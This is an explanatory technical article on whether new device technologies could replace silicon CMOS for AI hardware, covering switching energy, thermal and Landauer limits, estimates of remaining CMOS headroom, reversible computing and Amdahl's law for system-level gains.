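# Changing the hardware base of AI: new device technologies and the time and money they require

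## What it means to change the hardware base

The hardware base of a computer is the set of physical devices, materials and signals it uses to store and process information. Almost all artificial intelligence (AI) runs on silicon transistors arranged in CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor) circuits. Earlier computers used other bases, such as vacuum tubes. Laboratories and companies are now working on possible successors to silicon, including transistors made of carbon nanotubes or of sheets a few atoms thick, superconducting circuits, memory arrays that do arithmetic with electric currents, chips that compute with light, and circuits that use random noise to compute.

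People who expect such a successor often expect a gain of 100 to 1000 times. The share of that gain that would come from invention, rather than from money, factories and years of work, depends first on what counts as a change of base and which quantity is expected to grow.

### Transistors, gates and multiply-accumulates

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The type in nearly every processor, the field-effect transistor, has two terminals, called source and drain, connected by a strip of silicon called the channel. A thin layer of insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. A voltage on the gate produces an electric field that draws charge carriers into the channel, allowing current to flow between source and drain. Without that voltage, the channel holds too few carriers to conduct. Manufacturers make both n-type transistors, which switch on when the gate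 voltage is high, and p-type transistors, which switch on when it is low.

CMOS pairs n-type and p-type transistors. In the simplest circuit, the inverter, a p-type transistor connects the output to the power supply, an n-type transistor connects the output to ground, and one input wire controls both transistors. A high input (a 1) turns the n-type on and the p-type off, so the output falls to ground (a 0). A low input does the opposite. Four transistors make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers can build any logical function from NAND gates alone.

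In either resting state, one transistor of the pair is off, so very little current runs straight from supply to ground. Most of the energy is used when the output switches between 0 and 1. To raise an output from 0 to 1, the supply must charge the wire and the gates attached to it. If their capacitance (the charge they hold per volt) is *C* and the supply voltage is *V*, one full cycle of charging and discharging turns *CV*² of energy into heat. Halving the voltage therefore cuts the energy to a quarter.

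For about three decades, transistors ran on lower voltages as they shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling after the engineer Robert Dennard. It ended around 2005. As Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024) explain in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, a draft plan for the US Department of Energy, the voltage had come close to the level at which random thermal motion makes transistors leak current, and quantum tunnelling through ever thinner structures added more leakage. Much of the interest in new hardware bases dates from then.

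Circuits do arithmetic by combining many logic gates. To multiply two 8-bit numbers, a circuit does long multiplication in binary. It uses 64 gates to form all the digit-by-digit products, and rows of adders, each adder made of a handful of gates, sum them with the right shifts. One more adder adds the result to a running total. The multiplication and addition together are called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC.

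Neural networks consist mostly of MACs because of what a layer does. It takes a list of numbers *x*₁ … *x*ₙ and computes each of its outputs as

*y*ᵢ = *f*(*w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ),

where the weights *w* are the numbers that training has adjusted and *f* is some simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, MACs and only 4,096 evaluations of *f*. The attention step of a language model, which relates each fragment of text to the others, is also largely sums of products. So a device that did nothing but MACs could in principle take over the bulk of the arithmetic, and this is why so many proposals for new hardware aim at that one operation.

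### Four kinds of change

It helps to sort proposals for a new hardware base by how much of the existing industry they would leave in place.

The mildest change is a new kind of transistor made in a silicon fab (a factory that makes chips on wafers). The transistor's shape or the way it turns on changes, while the silicon, most of the machinery and the CMOS logic stay the same. The industry has already moved from flat transistors to upright fins, and then to gates that surround the channel. A likely successor is the CFET, which stacks the n-type and p-type transistors on top of each other. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that the Belgian research centre imec expects CFETs to become viable at what it calls the 0.7 nm generation (the name is a label, not a measured length). Tunnel transistors with silicon channels also belong in this category. Their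 charge carriers tunnel through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it as in an ordinary transistor, and engineers hope this will let them switch at a lower voltage.

A bigger change is to replace the silicon in the channel with a new material, such as carbon nanotubes or an atom-thin semiconductor. Signals are still voltages and circuits can still use complementary pairs, so chip designs and software largely carry over. Manufacturing has to change, but it is not yet clear how much. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, June 2026) describes how imec, the toolmaker ASML and the chipmaker TSMC made n-type and p-type transistors from atom-thin materials on a full-size 300 mm wafer using standard production tools. That is a good sign for these materials, though the result covers single transistors and not processors.

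Changing the signal carrier means representing a bit with something other than a voltage on a wire, such as a pulse of light or a quantum of magnetic flux in a superconducting loop. The arithmetic can stay binary, but the gates, memory and design software all need replacing, and the machine needs converters wherever it connects to conventional electronics.

The most radical change is a new principle of computing, which changes how physical processes carry out a calculation. In an analog memory array, each weight is the conductance of a memory cell and each input is a voltage. Ohm's law makes the current through a cell equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up, so a column of cells performs many MACs without logic gates. Other machines draw random samples from electrical noise, let coupled oscillators settle into a pattern, or manipulate quantum states.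 These approaches may give approximate answers or solve a different kind of problem, so algorithms have to change as well.

These categories overlap. An analog array can come out of a silicon fab, and a chip that multiplies with light intensities changes both the carrier and the principle. It is clearer what falls outside all of them. A chip whose layout imitates the brain but whose parts are CMOS transistors has a new architecture on the old base. IBM's NorthPole, which Kaarsberg and Shankar list as a digital neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chip, fits this description. It intermingles memory with arithmetic units to avoid moving data, and all of it is silicon logic. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip specialised for neural networks, is also a new architecture in CMOS. Such chips' gains over a general-purpose processor don't require changing the base, so a fair comparison has to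 count them as gains available in silicon.

Proposals also differ in how far along they are. This is usually measured by technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 (the basic principle has been observed) through 6 (a prototype works in conditions resembling real use) to 9 (the technology has been proven in operation). A forecast's date depends on which level it refers to. When Kaarsberg and Shankar give a technology's "timeline to maturity", they mean the time to TRL 6, which excludes the time needed to build factories. They decline to estimate when anything will reach the market because, they say, that depends largely on market forces and other non-technical matters.

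### Energy, throughput, latency and cost

"A thousand times better" can refer to at least five quantities.

Energy per operation is the number of joules one arithmetic step takes. The figure means little unless the number format and the parts of the system measured are also given. In figures that Kaarsberg and Shankar reproduce, adding two 8-bit integers takes 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a 45 nm generation chip and 0.007 on a 7 nm generation chip. One access to memory outside the chip takes about 1,300 picojoules, 185,000 times as much as the 7 nm addition. Accurate energy figures for an adder and for a whole computer can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

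Throughput is the number of operations a whole machine completes per second. Lower energy per operation raises it only if power is what holds the machine back. Suppose a chip may draw *P* watts, spends *E* joules per operation and has *N* arithmetic units that each complete *f* operations per second. Then

throughput = the smaller of *P*/*E* and *N* × *f*,

leaving aside a further cap from the speed of memory. Take an invented chip with 500 watts, 1 picojoule per operation and 300,000 units running at 2 billion operations per second. Power permits 500 trillion operations per second and the units permit 600 trillion, so power is the limit. Now let a new device cut the energy tenfold with nothing else changed. Power would permit 5,000 trillion, but the units still permit only 600 trillion. Throughput rises by a fifth, and the rest of the gain appears as a chip that draws 60 watts. The owner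 can collect most of the remainder by running eight such chips on the old power supply, but somebody has to make and pay for the other seven.

Power increasingly limits large AI installations, according to Aveek Sarkar of TSMC, who writes in Design & Reuse's *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI* (November 2026) that the difficulty of delivering power and removing heat is constraining the growth of computing. Sarkar reports a threefold rise in power per accelerator package over five years. TSMC has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the remedy, but a rise that large suggests that power is more than a side issue. Greater efficiency raises throughput almost proportionally when power is short and chips are plentiful, but mostly lowers the electricity bill when chips are short.

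Latency, the time one operation or one answer takes from start to finish, may not improve at all. A language model generates text one fragment at a time, and each fragment requires a pass through all the model's layers in order. Spreading a layer over more arithmetic units helps until communication between the units cancels out the time saved. After that, only faster steps help, and processor clocks have stayed near 3 billion cycles per second since the mid-2000s. Saving energy can even increase latency, because a transistor at a lower voltage uses less energy but also passes less current, so it takes longer to charge the next gate.

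The energy-delay product is the energy a device uses multiplied by the time it takes, so it rewards both energy efficiency and speed. A device that uses a tenth of the energy and takes a tenth of the time is 100 times better by this measure. The measure is reasonable for comparing switches but easy to misread elsewhere, because a 1000-fold improvement may mean about 32 times less energy and 32 times the speed, or 1000 times less energy at the same speed.

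Cost per operation is everything the owner pays over the machine's life, divided by the number of operations it completes. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws 1 kilowatt for five years, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity costs about $3,500, or about a tenth of the total. A device that cut the energy 1000-fold at the same purchase price and throughput would make each operation roughly 10 per cent cheaper. Spending on cooling equipment and grid connections also rises with power, so the true saving would be larger, but with numbers like these the chip is still most of the cost.

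### Where the figure of 100 to 1000 comes from

One source in the AI safety literature is a draft by the futurist Alexey Turchin about the ways an AI might improve itself. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, divides hardware improvement into four routes:

| Route | Turchin's expected gain |
| --- | --- |
| Faster serial computation | 2–5 times at most, in the early stages |
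| More machines running in parallel | "could perhaps be 100-1000 or more", depending on the starting size |
| Specialised accelerators, such as Google's TPU | 100–1000 times |
| A change in the type of electronic component | no figure |

Turchin's draft gives a firm estimate of a 100- to 1000-fold gain for specialised accelerators, which are CMOS chips, and a tentative one for acquiring more computers, which depends on money. Turchin writes only that earlier changes of components, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, each "enabled much higher performance". The draft doesn't derive its numbers, which read as rough guesses. Citing it for a 100- to 1000-fold gain from a new hardware base misapplies a figure from a different row of its table.

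The other prominent source is the target of a US government programme, Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), which the Department of Energy announced on 12 January 2022. In a slide presentation, Kaarsberg (2024), who leads the programme, gives its aim as doubling the energy efficiency of microelectronics "every two years or faster", for a gain of more than 1000-fold in two decades. Kaarsberg and Shankar derive this figure from ten doublings, which make 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They argue that the target is attainable because the industry kept up such a pace before, but it did so with the help of Dennard scaling, which has since ended.

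By the same arithmetic, the sometimes-cited figure of a 100-fold gain per decade is wrong. If efficiency doubles every *T* years, the gain after *t* years is 2^(*t*/*T*).

| Doubling time | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years (EES2) | 32 | 1,024 |
| 18 months | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 1 year | 1,024 | about 1 million |

At the EES2 pace, a 100-fold gain takes a little over 13 years. Achieving it in ten requires doubling every 18 months, or growth of 58 per cent a year instead of 41.

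The starting point of the goal has also shifted. Kaarsberg and Shankar ask where the industry should be in 2043. Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues count ten doublings from "the current status" in their 2025 conference paper, *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2) R&D Roadmap. V1.0 for Compute*. Signatories of the current *EES2 Pledge*, hosted by SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford, commit to working towards a 1000-fold improvement by 2040. Reaching that in the 18 years from the 2022 launch would require a doubling about every 22 months; at one doubling every two years, the count would have had to start in 2020.

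Interest has grown all the same. At a meeting at Stanford on 22 September 2026, the organisers planned to welcome the hundredth signatory, start an EES2 Alliance and publish the research roadmap, according to SLAC's advance notice, *EES2 4th Anniversary & Pledge Signing* (2026). The target was unchanged. The programme, SLAC's *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) Initiative* (2026), billed the day as a "Roadmap to the Next 1000X of Compute Efficiency" and listed speakers from AMD, Arm and Micron, among others.

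In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plots the number of transistors on central processors from 1975 to 2025 and concludes that Moore's law, the rule that this number doubles every two years, is "definitely slowing". The data come from a public processor database released in November (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). The plot doesn't measure energy efficiency, and it leaves out the graphics processors on which most AI runs. Still, its results contrast with the view of Kaarsberg and Shankar, who two years earlier cited chips with more than 100 billion transistors as evidence that the two-year doubling continued.

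EES2 also covers much more than a change of hardware base. Its 1000-fold target includes everything from materials to software, and Kaarsberg and Shankar state that no single technology on their list would deliver it alone. They look for near-term gains from instructions that use less energy, mid-term gains from devices such as tunnel transistors, and long-term gains from designing hardware and software together. They also report that AMD, the first company to sign the pledge, raised its own efficiency goal from 30-fold by 2025 to 100-fold by 2027. AMD's products are silicon CMOS, so if the company reaches that goal, it will do so without a new hardware base.

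## How much room physics leaves

How far the industry can get with its present hardware depends on how close today's chips are to physical limits. One set of limits applies to CMOS transistors at room temperature, and another, thousands of times lower, applies to any machine that erases information.

### From switching energy to the thermal floor

Switching a transistor once takes *CV*² of energy, where *C* is the capacitance of the gate and *V* is the supply voltage. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues simulated a present-day transistor whose gate surrounds the channel and found a capacitance of about 64 attofarads (*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, 2026). At 0.7 volts, *CV*² is 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 0.7² joules, or about 31 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule). The paper gives a range of 30 to 50 attojoules because the structures around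 the gate add some capacitance.

Lowering the voltage would cut this energy fastest. The obstacle is the thermal motion of electrons. A transistor that is off holds back the electrons in its source with an energy barrier, and a few of them always have enough thermal energy to cross it. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so the leakage current follows

*I* ∝ exp(*qV*/*kT*),

where *q* is the charge of an electron, *V* the gate voltage, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature *kT*/*q* is 26 millivolts. Changing the current tenfold therefore takes at least 26 × ln 10, or 60, millivolts on the gate, which engineers call the limit of 60 millivolts per decade. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, turn the formula around to find the lowest voltage that gives a wanted ratio between the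 on and off currents. A ratio of 10,000 takes four decades, or 240 millivolts. A real transistor needs more, because its gate controls the barrier imperfectly and because the current climbs more slowly once the transistor is properly on. Tunnel transistors escape this limit in principle, since their electrons don't climb over the barrier.

Engineers disagree about how low the voltage can go in practice. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the estimates. The theoretical minimum is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor passes at most about four times as much current when on as when off. Low voltage also slows a circuit down, so its transistors leak for longer during each operation. Zhai and colleagues found in 2005 that a multiplier uses the least total energy at about 0.2 volts. Others hold that a working chip needs 0.5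 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage down and 0.3 delivers enough current. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut switching energy by a factor of 12, while lowering it to 0.5 volts would cut it by a factor of two.

The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, whatever kind of device stores it. A memory cell that may hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 whatever it held leaves only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together can't shrink, so the surroundings must gain states by absorbing heat, at least *kT* ln 2 per bit. At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.003 attojoules, about a ten-thousandth of what a transistor now uses.

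Cooling a computer lowers the limit, which is proportional to temperature, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as that saves. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips with an estimated five times the minimum energy at −269 °C (4 kelvin), where that minimum is about 75 times lower than at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to pump one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to 300 kelvin. Adding this work to the heat brings the minimum total energy back to exactly the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators need considerably more work.

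A barrier of only *kT* ln 2 would be useless for storing a bit, because heat would carry the bit over it about half the time. The chance of a thermal error at each switching event is roughly exp(−*E*/*kT*) for a barrier of height *E*. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and a clock of 1.83 billion cycles per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip has about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching events per second. A barrier of 30 *kT* would then allow more than a million errors a second. At 60 *kT*, a single chip would make about one error every three months, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would make one about every minute. Mamaluy and colleagues put the minimum for logic that must always be right at about 100 *kT*, or 0.4 attojoules. They add that neural networks can tolerate occasional errors when they run, so hardware for them could go lower.

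### The energy ladder

Mamaluy and colleagues place these floors on one scale with the energy of working machines:

| Level | Energy | Main reason for the jump from the line above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasing one bit (Landauer limit) | 0.003 attojoules | – |
| Reliable switching (about 100 *kT*) | 0.4 attojoules | protection against thermal errors |
| One switch of a current transistor | 30–50 attojoules | hundreds of electrons per switch |
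| One digital MAC, logic only | 0.1–5 picojoules | thousands of switches, and wires |
| One operation, whole accelerator | 10–100 picojoules | memory, data movement and control |

At 0.7 volts each electron carries about 27 *kT*, so four electrons would be enough to exceed the reliability floor. Today's gate moves about 280 because it has to be large enough to control the channel, and the transistor has to pass enough current to charge the wires and gates that follow.

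A MAC uses more energy than a transistor mostly because it contains many transistors. Ho and colleagues describe a 4-bit multiplier made of 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two), or 368 transistors in total. Doubling the number of bits roughly quadruples the circuit, so an 8-bit multiplier takes about 1,500. Some of the difference in energy is an artefact of comparing technology from different years. The MAC figures come from a 2014 survey by the engineer Mark Horowitz, while the transistor is a 2026 model, and MACs, like 8-bit additions, have come to use less energy in the meantime.

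In a whole accelerator, fetching one number from memory can take hundreds of picojoules, and control circuits and idle units use more energy. Cooling and power conversion in the building multiply the total by a further 1.1 to 1.5. A better transistor leaves much of this energy use unchanged, which limits how much it can improve the whole machine (Amdahl's law).

Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). They conclude that a better digital switch alone can't reach it, since even the most efficient 8-bit MAC uses 0.1 picojoules, the top of that range. They prefer analog schemes that replace thousands of switching events with a few charge transfers. Their conclusion seems too strong, because if the switches and wires in that MAC used a tenth of the energy, it would take 10 femtojoules, well inside the target. Ho and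 colleagues set out to determine whether switches and wires can improve that much.

### What is left in CMOS

Their model adds the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

*E* = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

*Q* is the energy per transistor switch, and *N* is the number of switches in one operation. Each switch also charges one wire. *C* is the capacitance of a wire per metre, *L* is its average length and *V* is the voltage. Ho and colleagues give each quantity a range from roughly what engineers expect to the best they think physics allows.

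| Quantity | Range | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Q* | 0.03–1 attojoules | thermal noise, with different safety margins |
| *N*, for a 4-bit operation | 30–3,000 | a 300-transistor multiplier with a tenth of it active, up to one with tenfold overhead and nearly all of it active |
| *C* | 20–200 picofarads per metre | the present value, unchanged since 2007, and a tenth of it |
| *L* | 12.5–190 nanometres | five times the spacing between gates |
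| *V* | 0.1–0.6 volts | the voltage estimates above |

Ho and colleagues leave out leakage after checking its size. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamperes, a value reported for older designs, the chip would waste 520 watts, most of its 700-watt rating. Fin-shaped transistors leak so much less that the total comes to about 0.01 watts. The omission is convincing at present voltages but less so near 0.1 volts, and Ho and colleagues make it conditional on a sufficiently high supply voltage.

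Drawing random values from these ranges many times gives a distribution with a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. To compare this with a real chip, Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy and the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which is about 1/200 of the ceiling.

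In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1000 times. Their distribution has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so this range covers about one standard deviation on either side of the middle. Under their model, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true ceiling lies outside this range.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate depends on large improvements in transistors. It allows 0.21 femtojoules for a whole 4-bit operation, which is what four to seven switches of a current transistor use. Frank and Edwards are much more pessimistic. They expect about a twofold improvement from the industry's roadmap and perhaps another fourfold before thermal noise becomes a problem, or about eightfold in all. They expect the energy of a single logic signal, including the wires and gates it has to charge, to bottom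 out around 2030 at about 0.2 femtojoules, roughly what Ho and colleagues allow for the entire operation. If each switch used that much, even Ho and colleagues' leanest multiplier, with 30 switches, would use 6 femtojoules, only about seven times less than an H100 on the same scaling.

The disagreement is mainly about wires and other overhead. Frank and Edwards put this overhead at 30 to 40 times the energy of the bare transistor and expect it to remain. Ho and colleagues assume wires can become up to 20 times shorter, with a tenth of the capacitance per metre.

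The two estimates also cover different things. The eightfold figure is for gates, but chips can also improve by using fewer of them. Frank and Edwards calculate that energy efficiency rose about 41,600-fold between the supercomputers ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022, with roughly 200-fold coming from better devices and 200-fold from better architecture. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. Removing all of that overhead, which nobody expects to manage, would raise the potential improvement from eightfold to roughly 80-fold.

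Recent transistor progress has been slow. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's new sub-1 nm technology is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the company's 2 nm chip of 2021. A 70 per cent gain in five years is equivalent to doubling efficiency every six and a half years, whereas EES2 calls for doubling it every two years. IBM expects the technology to reach the market in about five years at the earliest.

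Accelerators have improved since the H100, partly through architecture and smaller number formats. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that the chips of early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. If these are 8-bit operations, as in the rest of its calculation, the ceiling from Ho and colleagues is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 120-fold improvement, with a range of roughly 30 to 600. If they are 4-bit operations, there is room for about a 470-fold improvement.

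Both ranges overlap the 100- to 1000-fold gain that people expect from a new hardware base, so a 100-fold gain is not by itself a reason to leave CMOS. Silicon may not be able to deliver that gain, however, because Ho and colleagues calculate what physics permits without showing how to build it. The low end of their range for gate spacing is 2.5 nanometres, compared with 48 today and a forecast of 38 for 2037. Chips with a spacing near 2.5 nanometres might well need the new channel materials that count as a change of base.

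### How far away the Landauer limit is

Forethought also calculates a ceiling on the efficiency of any technology that erases bits, as part of an argument about whether AI could speed up its own development. At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Assuming 10 erasures per operation, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times (6.5 orders of magnitude) today's 10¹³.

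The weak point is the assumption of 10 erasures. Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation destroys 8 bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one. Its estimate adds 2 more for intermediate steps. Eight is reasonable for the operation as a whole, but 2 is far too few for the intermediate steps in an ordinary circuit. Enlarging the 4-bit multiplier above to 8 bits gives 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. Each AND gate produces one signal and each adder two, a sum and a carry, so the next multiplication overwrites 64 + 2 × 56 = 176 signals.

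In principle, these signals contain very little information, because they all follow from the same 16 input bits. An ordinary circuit can't take advantage of this because it erases each signal separately. The multiplier could manage with 10 erasures only if it undid its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results. That would be reversible computing, but Forethought presents the figure as a limit for irreversible computing.

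With 176 bit erasures per operation, the ceiling drops to 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. Reliable switching at 100 *kT* instead of *kT* ln 2 lowers it by another factor of 144, to 1.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1,400 times the efficiency of a 2025 chip. The energy used in wires would lower it further. A conventional digital circuit could therefore achieve at most about three of Forethought's six and a half orders of magnitude of efficiency gains. Only machines that tolerate errors, compute reversibly or do arithmetic with far fewer switching events could achieve the rest.

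### The same chips, a thousandfold apart

Estimates of the energy current accelerators use per operation differ by a factor of 100 to 1000. Forethought starts from 10¹³ operations per joule, or 0.1 picojoules per operation, while Mamaluy and colleagues start from 10 to 100 picojoules.

Most of the gap comes from the number format:

| Machine | Arithmetic | Energy per operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
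| Frontier, whole supercomputer, sustained | 64-bit | 19 picojoules |
| H100, chip only, peak | 16-bit | 0.71 picojoules |
| H100, chip only, peak with half the weights zero | 8-bit | 0.18 picojoules |
| Forethought's figure for 2025 | probably 8-bit | 0.1 picojoules |

The Frontier and 8-bit rows are calculated from performance and power figures from Frank and Edwards. They report 0.253 picojoules per operation for the H100, but their inputs of 3.96 quadrillion operations per second and 700 watts give 0.177. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, going from 64 bits to 8 cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 64. Frontier's 19 picojoules would then become 0.3, close to the H100's figure.

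Even at 8 bits, reading from memory can widen the gap again. Ho and colleagues put a read from external memory at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 40 for an 8-bit weight. A chip that uses the weight for a single MAC, which counts as two operations on data sheets, uses 20 picojoules per operation for the read alone. If it serves 100 users at once and uses the weight for all of them, the read takes 0.2 picojoules per operation. The same accelerator can therefore be near either baseline, depending on its workload.

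The choice of baseline greatly affects how much improvement new hardware appears to offer. A device that used 100 femtojoules per operation, the upper end of the target set by Mamaluy and colleagues, would be 100 to 1000 times more efficient than their baseline but no more efficient than Forethought's.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could go below it. An ordinary AND gate does erase, because the inputs can't always be recovered from the output when it is 0. Its reversible replacement, the Toffoli gate, passes both inputs through and flips a third bit only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the inputs. Applying the gate again restores the original state.

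But leftover bits accumulate, and erasing them would bring the heat back. The physicist Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. As Works in Progress recounts, his computer runs forward, copies the answer and then runs the whole computation backward to its initial state. This takes about twice as many steps and requires extra memory for the intermediate results.

In CMOS, reversibility starts to pay off long before the Landauer limit comes into view. A conventional gate loses half of *CV*² in each transition however slowly its input arrives, because the full supply voltage stands across the transistor at the start. Adiabatic circuits instead use a supply voltage that ramps up and down gradually, so the voltage across the transistor stays small. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss for a ramp of duration *T* through a resistance *R* as

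*E* = (*RC*/*T*) × *CV*².

If *RC* is 10 picoseconds and the ramp takes a nanosecond, the loss is 1 per cent of *CV*², a fiftieth of the conventional loss. When the voltage ramps back down, the charge returns to the supply, but only if the circuit still has a path for it. Erasing a bit destroys that path. As Thornton points out, erasure in such a circuit dissipates the full *CV*², not *kT* ln 2. An adiabatic circuit therefore has to be reversible to keep its losses low, even at energies thousands of times above the Landauer limit.

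Slower ramps save energy only up to a point, because the energy lost to leakage grows with time. Before that point, halving the energy roughly doubles the time, so the energy-delay product doesn't improve. If a chip runs ten times slower, ten are needed to match the original speed, which isn't worthwhile as long as a chip costs far more to buy than to power. Most adiabatic circuits also carry every signal as a complementary pair, which roughly doubles the number of devices. Thornton expects the technique to suit repetitive work, including the arithmetic in accelerators, but not general-purpose processors.

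Frank and Edwards simulated how much more computing adiabatic CMOS could do than conventional CMOS within a fixed power budget. Their best case, about 400 times the conventional throughput, assumes roughly 10 milliwatts per layer of circuits. At ordinary voltages, the best result was a 21-fold advantage at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, whereas the H100 runs at about 86 watts per square centimetre. In their simulations, conventional throughput rises in proportion to power, but adiabatic throughput rises only with its square root. If that scaling held, the 21-fold advantage would disappear at the H100's power density. Keeping the advantage would therefore require manufacturing many layers of circuits and spreading the work over them so that each stays cool.

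Energy savings have been measured in shift registers and in complete systems. In a talk on controlling quantum computers, Zettaflops (2022) cites reversible shift registers that dissipated 10 to 1,000 times less energy than CMOS made with the same transistors. The larger savings came at slow speeds, and a shift register only moves bits. The leading example of a complete system is Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation when Vaire tested it in August 2025. Frank, who now works at Vaire, calls it the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip energy-recycling supply.

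Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Ice River ran at 500 megahertz on a 22 nm process. It also reports that a conventional circuit would have used 1.77 times as much energy to drive a bank of capacitors and 1.41 times as much for an adder, where simulations had predicted a factor of two. The adder figure is a saving of 29 per cent, in line with the other report. Vaire told eeNews Europe that it had kept the logic simple and put more effort into the power supply, and that a second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described the technology as still at the proof-of-concept stage in April 2026. In late November, none of the articles listed on Vaire's website included measurements from a second chip.

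The power supply may be the hardest part. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything at commercial scale. DeBenedictis blames the inductor, the coil that stores energy between one ramp and the next. A reversible chip draws about as much current as the conventional chip it replaces, so nearly all of the power passes in and out of the inductor every cycle. An inductor that loses a third of that energy each cycle limits the saving to about threefold, however good the logic is.

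DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which lose very little energy and store more of it in the same area. They have to be kept cold, which suits the chips that control quantum computers. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer would be enough for Horse Ridge, a controller chip that dissipates at most 165 milliwatts at 4 kelvin. An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

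## How much of a device's gain reaches the whole computer

A new switch or multiplier replaces only part of a computer. The rest uses as much energy as before, so a 1000-fold better device may improve the whole computer 10-fold, or hardly at all. Many published gains are also calculated for a single device or circuit, because nobody has yet built a whole computer with the new device.

### Amdahl's law for energy

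In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program does nothing for the time the other parts take. The same argument applies to energy. If a new device takes over work that uses a fraction *f* of a system's energy, and does that work with *g* times less, then

system gain = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*g*).

Suppose a device cuts energy use 1000-fold in the parts of a system that account for 90 per cent of its energy. Those parts now use 0.09 per cent of the original total, but the other 10 per cent is unchanged, so the system still uses 10.09 per cent of what it used before, a 9.9-fold gain. If those parts account for 99 per cent of the energy, the system uses 1.099 per cent of the original total, a 91-fold gain.

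| Share of energy covered | System gain, 10-fold device | System gain, 100-fold device | System gain, 1000-fold device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

If a new device replaces parts that use 90 per cent of a computer's energy, making the device 1000 times more efficient than those parts, rather than 100 times, improves the whole system's efficiency by only 8 per cent. Using the 100-fold device to replace parts that use 99 per cent of the energy, rather than 90 per cent, improves it more than fivefold. The whole system cannot become 1000 times more efficient while the unchanged parts use more than 0.1 per cent of today's energy.

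The formula assumes that engineers swap in the new device and change nothing else. Redesigning the rest of the computer could produce a larger gain. If arithmetic took almost no time or energy, for example, a chip could recalculate some numbers instead of storing and fetching them.

### Where an accelerator's energy goes

A computer with a better arithmetic device still needs energy for memory, data movement, control circuits, power delivery and cooling. If the device is analog or optical, the computer also needs energy for converters.

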